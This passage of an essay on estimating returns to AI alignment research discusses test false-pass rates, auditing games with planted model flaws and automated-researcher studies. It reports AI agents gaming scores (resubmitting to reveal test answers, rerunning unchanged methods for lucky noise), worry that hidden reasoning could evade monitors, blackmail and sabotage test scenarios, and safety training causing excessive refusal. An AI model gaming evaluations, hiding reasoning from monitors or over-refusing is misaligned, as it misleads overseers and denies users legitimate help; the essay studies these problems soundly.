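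The other part, getting the benefits sooner, is usually larger. He illustrates it with fusion power, using rough guesses of $5 billion in annual research spending, $1,000 billion in annual benefits, and a 50% chance of success by the time people have spent 100 times as much as they have so far. These guesses give a benefit of about $22 per dollar spent. The benefits of fusion would start soon after success, because anyone can see whether a reactor produces cheap electricity. An alignment method produces most of its benefit only when someone decides to rely on it. If people can't tell that it works, they may wait years to use it, or may already be relying on another method that doesn't work.

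### Learning how hard the problem is

The model has so far used a fixed range of difficulties, but people disagree about the range too. Suppose one group puts the upper limit at 10,000 researcher-years and another puts it at 1,000,000, while both put the lower limit at 100. The first group expects each doubling to add 15 points and the second expects 7.5, so their slopes differ by a factor of 2.

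If researchers could recognise success, their failures would help settle this disagreement. The first group gave a 15% chance that the problem would still be unsolved after 5,000 researcher-years, and the second gave a 58% chance. A known failure at that point would therefore favour the second group's view by 3.8 to 1, and someone who had started at even odds would now put 79% on it. A known failure at 10,000 researcher-years would rule out the first group's view. Davidson uses the same method to compare AGI forecasts, giving each an initial weight and then reducing the weight of those that had made the failure to date seem unlikely.

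If nobody can recognise success, the odds stay at 1:1 after 5,000 researcher-years or 50,000, because both groups expected no visible sign of success and saw none. By 20,000 researcher-years, the first group is certain that the problem is solved, while the second puts the probability at 58%. Recording more effort won't help them settle the disagreement.

Cotton-Barratt argues that mistakes about the upper limit don't matter much for comparing causes, because the limit enters the estimate through a logarithm. He thinks this part of the estimate is unlikely to change the answer by more than about a factor of ten. That defence is reasonable here, because the two groups' slopes differ only by a factor of 2, which is small if one cause gets a thousand times as much money as another. But it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to release an AI system, because the groups also disagree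 about whether alignment is already solved.

Even a public record of which problems remain unsolved can be wrong. Thomas Bloom's online database lists more than 1,000 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI research agent on the 700 then marked as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team could address 13 of these problems, 8 of which already had solutions in the literature. One of those solutions was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed not to realise they had solved an Erdős problem.

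In that database, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched online for a solution and not found one. Feng and colleagues concluded that those 8 problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. A forecaster who counted the decades they were open as decades of failed attempts would have concluded that they were hard.

### Tests that sometimes pass an unsolved problem

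Alignment researchers have tests, so in practice they have some evidence, but not certainty, about whether the problem is solved. A test can be wrong in two ways. A system can fail even though its alignment problem is solved, or pass even though the problem isn't solved, for example because the test measures a proxy. The false pass rate is the chance of the second error.

In the example, there is a one in three chance that the problem is solved at 1,000 researcher-years. Let a test approve 95% of systems whose problem is solved, and write f for its false pass rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the problem is solved after a pass is

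(1/3 × 0.95) / (1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × f)

The table also includes the chance after a failed test, which uses the same rule with the rejection rates.

| False pass rate | Chance it is solved after a pass | Chance it is solved after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 3% |
| 20% | 70% | 3% |
| 50% | 49% | 5% |
| 95% | 33% | 33% |

At a false pass rate of 95%, the test passes good and bad systems equally often, so its results give no information. At 50%, a pass is weak evidence, since it leaves the chance of success at about even. A fail is still very informative, because the test rarely rejects a system that should pass.

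Failed tests can therefore restore much of the evidence that researchers lose when they can't recognise success directly. In the disagreement about the upper limit, a failed test at 5,000 researcher-years favours the harder case by 3.0 to 1 if the false pass rate is 20%, and by 2.6 to 1 if it is 50%, not far from the 3.8 to 1 for a known failure. A pass favours the easier case by only 1.6 to 1 or 1.3 to 1 at the same false pass rates. So forecasters could learn a lot about difficulty if systems kept failing their tests, but the evidence would be much weaker once developers had trained the systems until they passed.

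The Erdős project provides figures for mathematics, though not for alignment. Human graders gave a definite verdict on 200 of the AI agent's candidate solutions that had passed an automated filter. They found 63 technically correct, but Feng and colleagues judged that only 13 of these addressed the problem Erdős had meant. The other 50 were valid answers to a misstated or misinterpreted question.

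If we treat technical correctness as the test, all 13 good solutions pass, but so do 50 of the 187 others, a false pass rate of 27%. Because good solutions are rare, only 21% of the solutions that pass are good. Formal proof-checking software wouldn't fix this, since it checks a proof against the statement someone gives it. A developer with a precise but slightly wrong specification of aligned behaviour would have the same problem.

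The team also found that checking for earlier solutions and for the intended meaning took longer than checking the mathematics. Their count of new solutions found by the AI alone was once as high as 9, an overstatement of 80%, and fell to 5 after these further checks.

### More research or better tests?

A developer who releases a system whenever it passes the test can make better decisions by doing more research, which makes it more likely that the problem is solved, or by improving the test, which makes it more likely that the developer notices if it isn't. The next table starts from 1,000 researcher-years and a 20% false pass rate. An unsafe approval is a pass when the problem is unsolved, and a safe approval is a pass when it is solved. The table gives both as percentages of all cases, including those where the system fails the test.

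| | Chance the problem is solved | Unsafe approvals | Safe approvals | Chance it is solved after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 70% |
| Double the research | 43% | 11.3% | 41.2% | 78% |
| Halve the false pass rate | 33% | 6.7% | 31.7% | 83% |
| Do both | 43% | 5.7% | 41.2% | 88% |

Doubling the research mostly produces more safe approvals. It hardly reduces unsafe ones, because it adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of success and the test would have caught most of the failures anyway. To get unsafe approvals down to 6.7% through research alone, the field would have to grow tenfold, to 10,000 researcher-years. Halving the false pass rate also gets them down to 6.7%, but it doesn't increase safe approvals.

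With these numbers, halving the false pass rate is better than doubling the research if the loss from an unsafe release is more than about twice the gain from a safe one, both measured against not releasing. Below that ratio, doubling the research is better.

If the loss from an unsafe release is much larger, neither improvement may be enough. At the starting point, releasing after a pass is worthwhile only if an unsafe release is less than 2.4 times as bad as a safe one is good. Doubling the research raises that limit to 3.6, and halving the false pass rate raises it to 4.75. For someone who thinks an unsafe release is ten times as bad, releasing after a pass isn't worthwhile in any of the four cases. At 1,000 researcher-years, they would need a false pass rate below 4.75%, or below 0.5% if they thought it was a hundred times as bad. With the original test, research alone wouldn't justify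 release at the ten-times ratio until the field reached about 11,000 researcher-years.

People who worry about AI catastrophe usually have much larger losses than this in mind. For them, these calculations favour spending on tests, at least while the tests have false pass rates anywhere near 20%. I expect that conclusion to hold for a fairly wide range of inputs, though the exact figures depend on the illustrative inputs used here.

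 The cost of each option matters too, and nobody has measured how much work it takes to halve a false pass rate.

Extra research could also make the tests worse if AI agents do it. According to Bowkis and colleagues, agents that share weights, training processes and data are likely to make correlated mistakes, and the volume of their work makes the correlations harder to spot. In the example, if doubling the research also raised the false pass rate from 20% to more than about 23.5%, unsafe approvals would increase.

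Researchers can estimate the false pass rate by running a test on model organisms, which are deliberately misaligned models, but the estimate is uncertain. If 6 out of 30 passed, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 39%. After a pass, the chance that the problem is solved could then range from 55% to 86%, even if model organisms are as hard to catch as the models researchers are worried about.

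### Does a model of ignorance need calibration?

A defender of the single-problem model could reply that the model was never meant to be calibrated, because it describes the beliefs of someone who has no idea how hard a problem is, even to an order of magnitude. On this view, the slope needs no supporting data, just as a 50% chance of heads needs none for a coin nobody has tossed.

This is a good defence of the curve's shape, but it leaves the slope without any support from transistor data. The slope comes only from someone's guesses about the range of difficulty, so it would be the same if chip density had doubled every ten years instead of every two.

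We can't derive the slope from ignorance either. Cotton-Barratt's rule of at most about 30% for any tenfold range limits it to about 9 points per doubling, so the example here, at 10 points, is slightly too confident by that standard. But the rule sets no minimum. Someone who spreads their beliefs evenly over ten factors of ten gets 3 points per doubling, and they can claim to be at least as ignorant. Similarly, Davidson got both 20% and 4% for AGI by 2036 from the same framework by using different starting points.

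Cotton-Barratt thinks data on whole fields support the single-problem model. Log returns in a field are some evidence that the difficulties of its problems are spread evenly across orders of magnitude. If so, a new problem picked at random from that field would have the kind of difficulty distribution the single-problem model assumes.

The argument supports the shape, but to get the slope we also need to know the total number of problems in the field. Suppose researchers solve ten problems with each doubling of effort. If the field contains 100 problems, each has a 10% chance of being solved in a given doubling, but if it contains 1,000, the chance is 1%. We can learn from the field's history how many problems people solved, but not how many there were. Transistor density is even less help, because nobody knows how many separate problems people had to solve to achieve a 32-fold improvement.

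Alignment also probably doesn't resemble a random problem from any field with good data. Cotton-Barratt uses the single-problem model on the grounds that one discovery dwarfs the rest, but that is also a reason to expect the field's other problems to be a poor guide.

### Estimating difficulty from solved problems

Cotton-Barratt suggests that data could be used more directly, by estimating the shape parameter of a Pareto distribution from a very broad class of problems that people have solved. When a reader of the Global Priorities Project's copy asked whether any set of solved problems followed that distribution, he replied that he hadn't really been defending it.

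Using only solved problems is misleading because the hardest ones are missing. If 100 problems with the difficulty range from the example each receive 1,000 researcher-years, researchers will solve about 33, all with difficulties between 100 and 1,000. Someone who looked only at those 33 would infer an upper limit of 1,000 and a slope of 30 points per doubling, which is three times the correct slope.

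The remedy is to include the unsolved problems and record how long people have been working on them. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes an attempt to do this with conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, using data that AI Impacts, a research group, collected in 2014 and updated in 2020. The analysis used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture had about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year.

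If effort grows steadily, a constant chance per year implies a slope. If cumulative effort on a conjecture rises by 3% a year, a 0.6% annual chance implies an α of about 0.2, and each doubling of effort resolves about 13% of the conjectures still open. At 5% growth, α would be about 0.12 and each doubling would resolve about 8%. Nobody has a record of the effort spent on each conjecture, so the growth rates are guesses.

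Including unsolved conjectures doesn't remove all selection bias. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make conjectures look easier than they are. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would have the opposite effect. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

Davidson used the conjecture data as one of four reference classes for AGI and considered it the least informative, even though it had the best data. He gave the most weight to ambitious technologies that a scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes in that class, with a median completion time of 75 years, and acknowledged that choosing successful fields biased the list. His estimates of the chance of success in the first year ranged from 1 in 50 on optimistic assumptions to 1 in 300 on conservative ones. He described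 all four arguments as fairly weak.

The conjecture data are also out of date, because AI has changed how quickly mathematical problems are solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. With a half-life of 117 years, we would expect about 3 in every 1,000 open conjectures to be solved in six months. Log returns could still hold if AI has multiplied the effective effort on these problems, but calendar years are no longer a usable proxy for effort.

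Lists of solved problems also include only those whose solutions someone has recognised, and this kind of selection matters more for alignment. In mathematics, solutions are unusually easy to recognise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen so that a computer program can check any proposed answer. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, any two of which agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check a proposed matrix in a fraction of a second, even though finding one is very hard.

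Researchers who can check their answers can discard bad ideas quickly, so their problems may need less effort than equally deep problems without such a check. In that case, a slope estimated from solved problems would be too steep for alignment. To correct for this, a forecaster would need to know how much effort went into problems that people solved without realising it at the time. The 8 Erdős problems with forgotten solutions are partial examples, but people could confirm the solutions decades later only because a written proof can still be checked.

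## What do existing measures of alignment progress show?

Alignment researchers can check the answers to some problems because they set the problems themselves. For example, they can plant a flaw in a model and see whether anyone finds it, or hide a dataset's correct labels and see how well a model learns without them. They have turned exercises like these into scores, and in 2026 one team plotted its score against the hours of research that went into raising it. That plot is the closest thing alignment has to the records for transistors and crops.

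### Counting planted flaws

In much of machine learning, researchers know which number they want to improve. Architecture researchers, for example, want lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from a given training budget. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, complains that alignment has no such number. He says this makes it hard to tell which approaches deserve more investment, and people defer to a few prominent researchers who don't all agree.

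Marks, who works at Anthropic, proposes a score for one part of the field, alignment auditing, the search for worrying goals or behaviour in a model. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time. Researchers can therefore run the same game repeatedly, with and without a new tool, and compare how often the agents win. Marks suggests that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise this win rate on a standard set of models.

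Marks's proposal would change, for example, how researchers test new techniques for model diffing, the study of how two models differ. At present, a researcher might try a technique on a few models and see whether the results look right. Marks would have them give it to an auditing agent and test whether the agent gets better at discovering, say, that a model trained to write insecure code has become misaligned in other ways.

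When auditors report a problem in an ordinary model, researchers can check whether it is real, but they can't tell how many other problems the auditors missed. In model organisms, the flaws are planted and known, so researchers can count the misses and estimate the auditors' false pass rate, at least for flaws like the planted ones.

The game leaves out flaws that arise by accident, and Marks says it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence about auditing came from planted ones. His main test model, for example, got its flaw partly from training on documents that more or less state it, so an auditor who finds one of those documents immediately understands most of the flaw. The training also left the model stranger and less coherent than anything a company would release. Marks suggests also testing agents on models whose faults came to light after release, such as the version of GPT-4o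 that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Those tests would add natural flaws, but only ones that somebody has already noticed.

In 2025 the win rate was still far from usable for estimating the rate of progress. Marks and his colleagues had only one high-quality model for open-ended audits, so they had to use it both to develop and to test their agents. Building it had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, although Marks thought he could make another in 1.5 to 3 months.

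He also expects researchers will have to keep changing the set of test models as AI changes, which would break the series. If agents win 60% of games on the old set and 40% on a harder new one, the drop doesn't mean their tools have got worse. Researchers could link the two series by running the old tools on the new set, much as statisticians link the old and new series when they change the basket of goods in a price index.

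### Are bad metrics worse than none?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Marks that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they mislead people. He argues that the best science produces new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. The bigger the advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it will solve. Physicists after Galileo, for example, would not have known which number to try to improve. Ngo wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, instead of optimising a proxy that someone else designed.

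Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none. He says he is defending one particular metric rather than metrics in general, and he thinks critics should explain what is wrong with it. He also argues that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. In 1945 atomic physicists did this by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

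I think that example supports Marks better than his general argument does. Energy per gram meant the same thing before and after nuclear physics. A win rate could also remain meaningful when theories change, because a new theory of how models think ought to help auditors find flaws, whatever concepts it uses. Ngo's objection is stronger against scores tied to a particular method, such as how neatly a technique breaks a model into parts, since a better theory might abandon those parts.

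Other commenters accepted the idea of a score but doubted this one. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, worried that the test models would differ too much from the cases that concern him most. Today's models are bad at hiding secret aims, so auditors can often expose those aims just by prompting the models in many ways, and he doesn't expect that to work on the systems he fears. Another commenter would hesitate to call a new model aligned even if auditors found the planted flaw every time, because a model working against its auditors would exploit any blind spots they still had.

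Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, expects most techniques to score near 0% or 100% on any given test model. He therefore cares little whether a tool raises an agent's win rate from 50% to 60%, and thinks most of the value lies in building models on which every existing method fails. Anthropic has since built a similar test for AI monitors, SLEIGHT-Bench (2026), from transcripts that exploit the monitors' blind spots.

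If Roger is right, the overall win rate mainly reflects how many kinds of flaw somebody knows how to find. That would fit Cotton-Barratt's model of a field with many separate problems, but the slope of the win rate over time would depend on which flaws were in the set. A set with many easy flaws and a few very hard ones would show fast progress and then almost none, even if researchers were learning at a steady rate.

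Despite these disputes, more researchers have moved towards measurable goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer the inner workings of models and now measures its progress with empirical feedback.

### A score plotted against research hours

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do alignment research and tracked their score over hours of work. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

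The researchers score a method by its performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

The student is the strong model after it learns from the weak teacher. "Accuracy with correct labels" is the accuracy of the same strong model when it learns from the right answers instead. Suppose the teacher is 60% accurate and the strong model would be 80% accurate if it learned from correct labels. A student with 64.6% accuracy then has a PGR of 0.23, and one with 79.4% accuracy has a PGR of 0.97.

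Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset about which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings through a forum, and reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 agent-hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favours the agents in one respect, because the two people were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. Still, the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is very large, and it held on test data partly from different sources than the training data.

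The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One was to change the answer to a single test question and resubmit to see whether the PGR went up, which reveals the correct answer. Another was to train many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point, keep the luckiest, and use it to train the next generation. On a set of maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On a coding task, they ran the code to see whether it worked.

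None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around 10 across hundreds of hours. Because of these shortcuts, Wen and colleagues kept the maths and coding datasets out of the main search and used them to test whether the agents' ideas worked elsewhere.

They tested two ideas from the chat dataset on the maths and coding datasets, allowing some retuning but no change of method. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's unaided guesses, which were much worse there.

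The researchers also tried one of the better ideas, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between replies. This is plausible, but they haven't shown that another way would work.

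### What would a slope from that curve describe?

The first difficulty in fitting a log-returns model to the agents' plot of score against effort is the scale of the score. Suppose, for illustration, that the agents passed the human score of 0.23 after 50 hours. The remaining 750 hours then contain four doublings of effort, which raised PGR by 0.74 in total, or about 0.19 each. Another doubling would raise PGR to about 1.16, which would mean the student did better with a weak teacher than with correct labels.

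We could instead record the fraction of the gap that remains. It fell from 0.77 to 0.03 over four doublings, or by an average factor of about 2.25 per doubling. If it kept falling at that rate, the next doubling would add less than 0.02 to PGR. The two scales give forecasts that differ more than tenfold, even though both use the same two observations.

The effort axis has problems too. It counts the agent-hours in one run but leaves out the earlier research the agents started from and the work of the people who built the datasets, removed obvious shortcuts and developed the agents. An agent-hour is also not a stable unit, because what an agent gets done in an hour depends on the model that runs it and on its instructions. Agents that each began with a different research direction improved much faster than agents left to choose their own, and most of the latter soon converged on a few approaches.

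The slope of this curve would show how quickly a team of these agents improves methods for one dataset and one pair of small models. That would help someone decide whether to run the same agents for another day, but it would be little help in estimating how far another million dollars would advance alignment. PGR can be calculated only where people already have the correct labels and hide them, and nobody has those labels when people supervise a system that knows more than they do. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that most alignment research has no outcome that can be graded this way. They hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with the rest, and they now see designing good measures as the main bottleneck.

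### Ten failures in small models

Later in 2026, Anthropic researchers Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried the same approach on misbehaviour itself in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten problems that already had public benchmarks: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result.

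On each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the safety gap that a method closed, meaning how far it moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one. On one hallucination benchmark, for example, the untrained model scored 0.577, so a method that raised the score to about 0.79 would close half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. Uneven progress lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. Shares of 80%, 80% and 5% have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%, and if any share is zero or negative, the overall score is zero.

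The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Researchers then tried the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the trained models did better than the untrained model on all ten failures. The chosen methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Finally, the researchers ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test to try to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

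For a human baseline, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. But the human figure is the average of six people's ideas, and the agents' advantage over the best human idea was only about 20%.

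The people also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining those methods.

Picking the best of 150 scores also inflates the result. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points. The best score so far would be about 5 points too high after 10 methods and about 8 points too high after 150. Because this error grows with effort, it would steepen the slope of a graph of best score against effort, even though nobody had found a better method. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope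 that random error would raise its score.

The monitors read the agents' written reasoning, where attempts to cheat still tended to show up, but that may not last. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If cheating agents stop writing out their reasoning, the measured rate of cheating could fall while the true rate rises.

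The study also includes a trial closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best dataset, of only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, nearly as much as the 72% closed by the released Opus 4.8. Petri was an independent check on the results for the small models, but not in this trial, because the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself.

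### Higher scores without better behaviour

The good results on unseen tests depended on using several benchmarks at once. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the team hadn't worked on, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and −12% on the other, meaning the model got worse.

Chen and colleagues repeated this with three jailbreak benchmarks and a separate team for each. The typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own team's benchmark. On benchmarks the teams hadn't worked on, the winning methods made almost no difference on average. A funder watching only the chosen benchmark would have seen rapid progress in all three cases.

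Even with several benchmarks, the score was less closely linked to behaviour near the top of the ranking. For two of the failures, the researchers took methods from different points in the ranking and audited each method 100 times with Petri. The table gives the audit scores, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer.

| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
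| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, a middling method achieved 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement. For deception, the best method did no better than the middling one. The lowest-ranked deception method slightly improved benchmark scores, but its model behaved worse in the audit than the untrained model.

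Chen and colleagues offer three explanations and say they can't yet choose between them. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks. The small models may already have been behaving almost as safely as they could. Or returns may be logarithmic in the benchmark score, so that going from 10% to 20% of the gap improves the audit as much as going from 20% to 40%. In that case, returns only look flat because the researchers ranked the methods or plotted the scores on a linear scale.

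Even the logarithmic explanation wouldn't give a slope for research effort. It relates one score to another, and a funder would have to connect several such relationships. Write R for cumulative effort, B for the benchmark score, A for the audit score (reversed so that higher is safer) and T for what the funder wants, which is good behaviour where it matters. Then

dT/d(ln R) = dB/d(ln R) × dA/dB × dT/dA

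The agents' records give some idea of dB/d(ln R), the benchmark gain from more research. The audits give a rough idea of dA/dB, the change in audit score that comes with a better benchmark score, and suggest that for deception it fell to about zero in the upper half of the ranking. Nobody has measured dT/dA, the real improvement that comes with a better audit score. If any of the three factors is close to zero, the slope is too, even if the benchmark score is rising steeply.

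The choice of failures probably makes the first factor look larger than it would be for other failures. The researchers accepted a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, so that there was room to improve, and then picked the model with the most room. They also chose failures that appear within minutes. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to show up only when agents work for days, which would make each experiment much longer. Some failures are so new or rare that no benchmark exists for them. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models usually go through.

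### Safer, more capable or less useful?

An older worry was that safety scores were really measuring general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* on 26 chat models of the time. They combined each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

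At the time, people often measured alignment by how much users liked a model's answers. Two such benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations with capability of 79% and 62%, compared with an average correlation of 68% among the capability tests themselves. Scores on both benchmarks were also closely related to the amount of computation used in training, so a company could raise its "alignment" score just by building a bigger model. Ren and colleagues found the same problem in many other safety benchmarks, and called presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". They also warned that a low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than capability, not that the benchmark is good.

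Spending on both computation and alignment research has grown, so anyone who estimates a slope from successive generations of models would credit researchers with improvements that came from larger models. Economists had the same difficulty with total factor productivity and research effort, which rose together for decades.

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each model with an untrained copy of itself, so none of the gain could come from size. But under their design, a model can look safer by becoming less useful. On two of the jailbreak benchmarks, the best-scoring methods made the model refuse too much. On HarmBench, one of the two, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, while those that passed closed 29%. In the worst case, a model complied with 6% of harmless requests.

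The main experiments rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. But these checks used only 200 or 300 questions each, so they could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of the failures the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Any one drop could be due to chance, but a drop for every method suggests that part of the safety gain came with a loss of usefulness. A slope based on the safety score alone would leave out that loss.

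### Two ways to get the same score

The clearest evidence on whether gains carry over comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different kinds of data, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

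| Training data | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | 30 | about 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The last two kinds of training worked equally well on the test. The model trained to give advice did best on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, although its training looked much less like the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

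The table also shows why training data is a poor measure of research effort. Going from 30 to 85 million tokens, about one and a half doublings, cut misbehaviour from 3% to 1%. But the researchers' real discovery was that 3 million tokens of a different kind had the same effect. A funder could use a slope fitted to the amount of data to estimate the cost of repeating a method on a larger scale, but not to predict how often researchers will find a better one.

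The same problem affected models that people were using. Anthropic's models have scored near zero on blackmail since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the company had trained that model on artificial scenarios similar to the test. In situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't received that training. Both models scored close to zero on blackmail, so a chart of blackmail rates would not show this more important improvement.

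This kind of training raises the false pass rate in the earlier example about testing. If there is a one in three chance that the problem is solved, and 20% of unsolved cases pass, a pass raises that chance to 70%. If developers train on something so similar to the test that 80% of unsolved cases pass, a pass raises it to only 37%.

Other training did carry over to the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Few if any of these texts resembled the test, but training on them cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In a further experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a round of reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

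OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a similar idea. Partway through a model's training, researchers gave it documents about aligned or misaligned AI. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The kind of document made little difference on more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so OpenAI's result doesn't refute Anthropic's, but it does show that a gain in one company's training system may not appear in another's.

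The effect of an alignment method also depends on the training that came before it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. Researchers therefore can't measure a method's effect once and assume it will be the same for every later model.

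By May 2026, Anthropic had used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards. Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, nevertheless wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is not a measured rate, but it covers more of Anthropic's work than the blackmail experiments do. To estimate real improvement from benchmark gains, a funder would need a separate conversion rate for each training method. Developers can currently estimate that rate only after training a model and testing it on something new.

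## What do people use in place of measured returns?

A funder who has to set an alignment budget now can't wait for developers to learn how far each benchmark gain applies beyond the benchmark, but still needs an estimate of how much good the money does. In practice, people assume a number, borrow one from other fields, or ask experts.

### A year of GDP for half the removable risk

Charles Jones, a co-author of the transistor study, had no measured slope to use when he turned to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats catastrophe from AI as a one-time risk to everybody's life. He asks how much people should spend on reducing it if they care only about themselves. His risk function is

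δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, x is spending per person and N is the number of people. The share of the risk that money could ever remove is φ, so (1 − φ)δ₀ remains however much people spend. The last parameter, α, sets how quickly spending removes the rest. Jones expresses it through a more intuitive number, ξ, which is the share of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate.

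His baseline values are 1% for δ₀ and 0.5 for both φ and ξ. The first year's worth of GDP then cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount gets it below 0.5%. If people spend a share s of GDP every year for T years, the formula becomes

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(sT)

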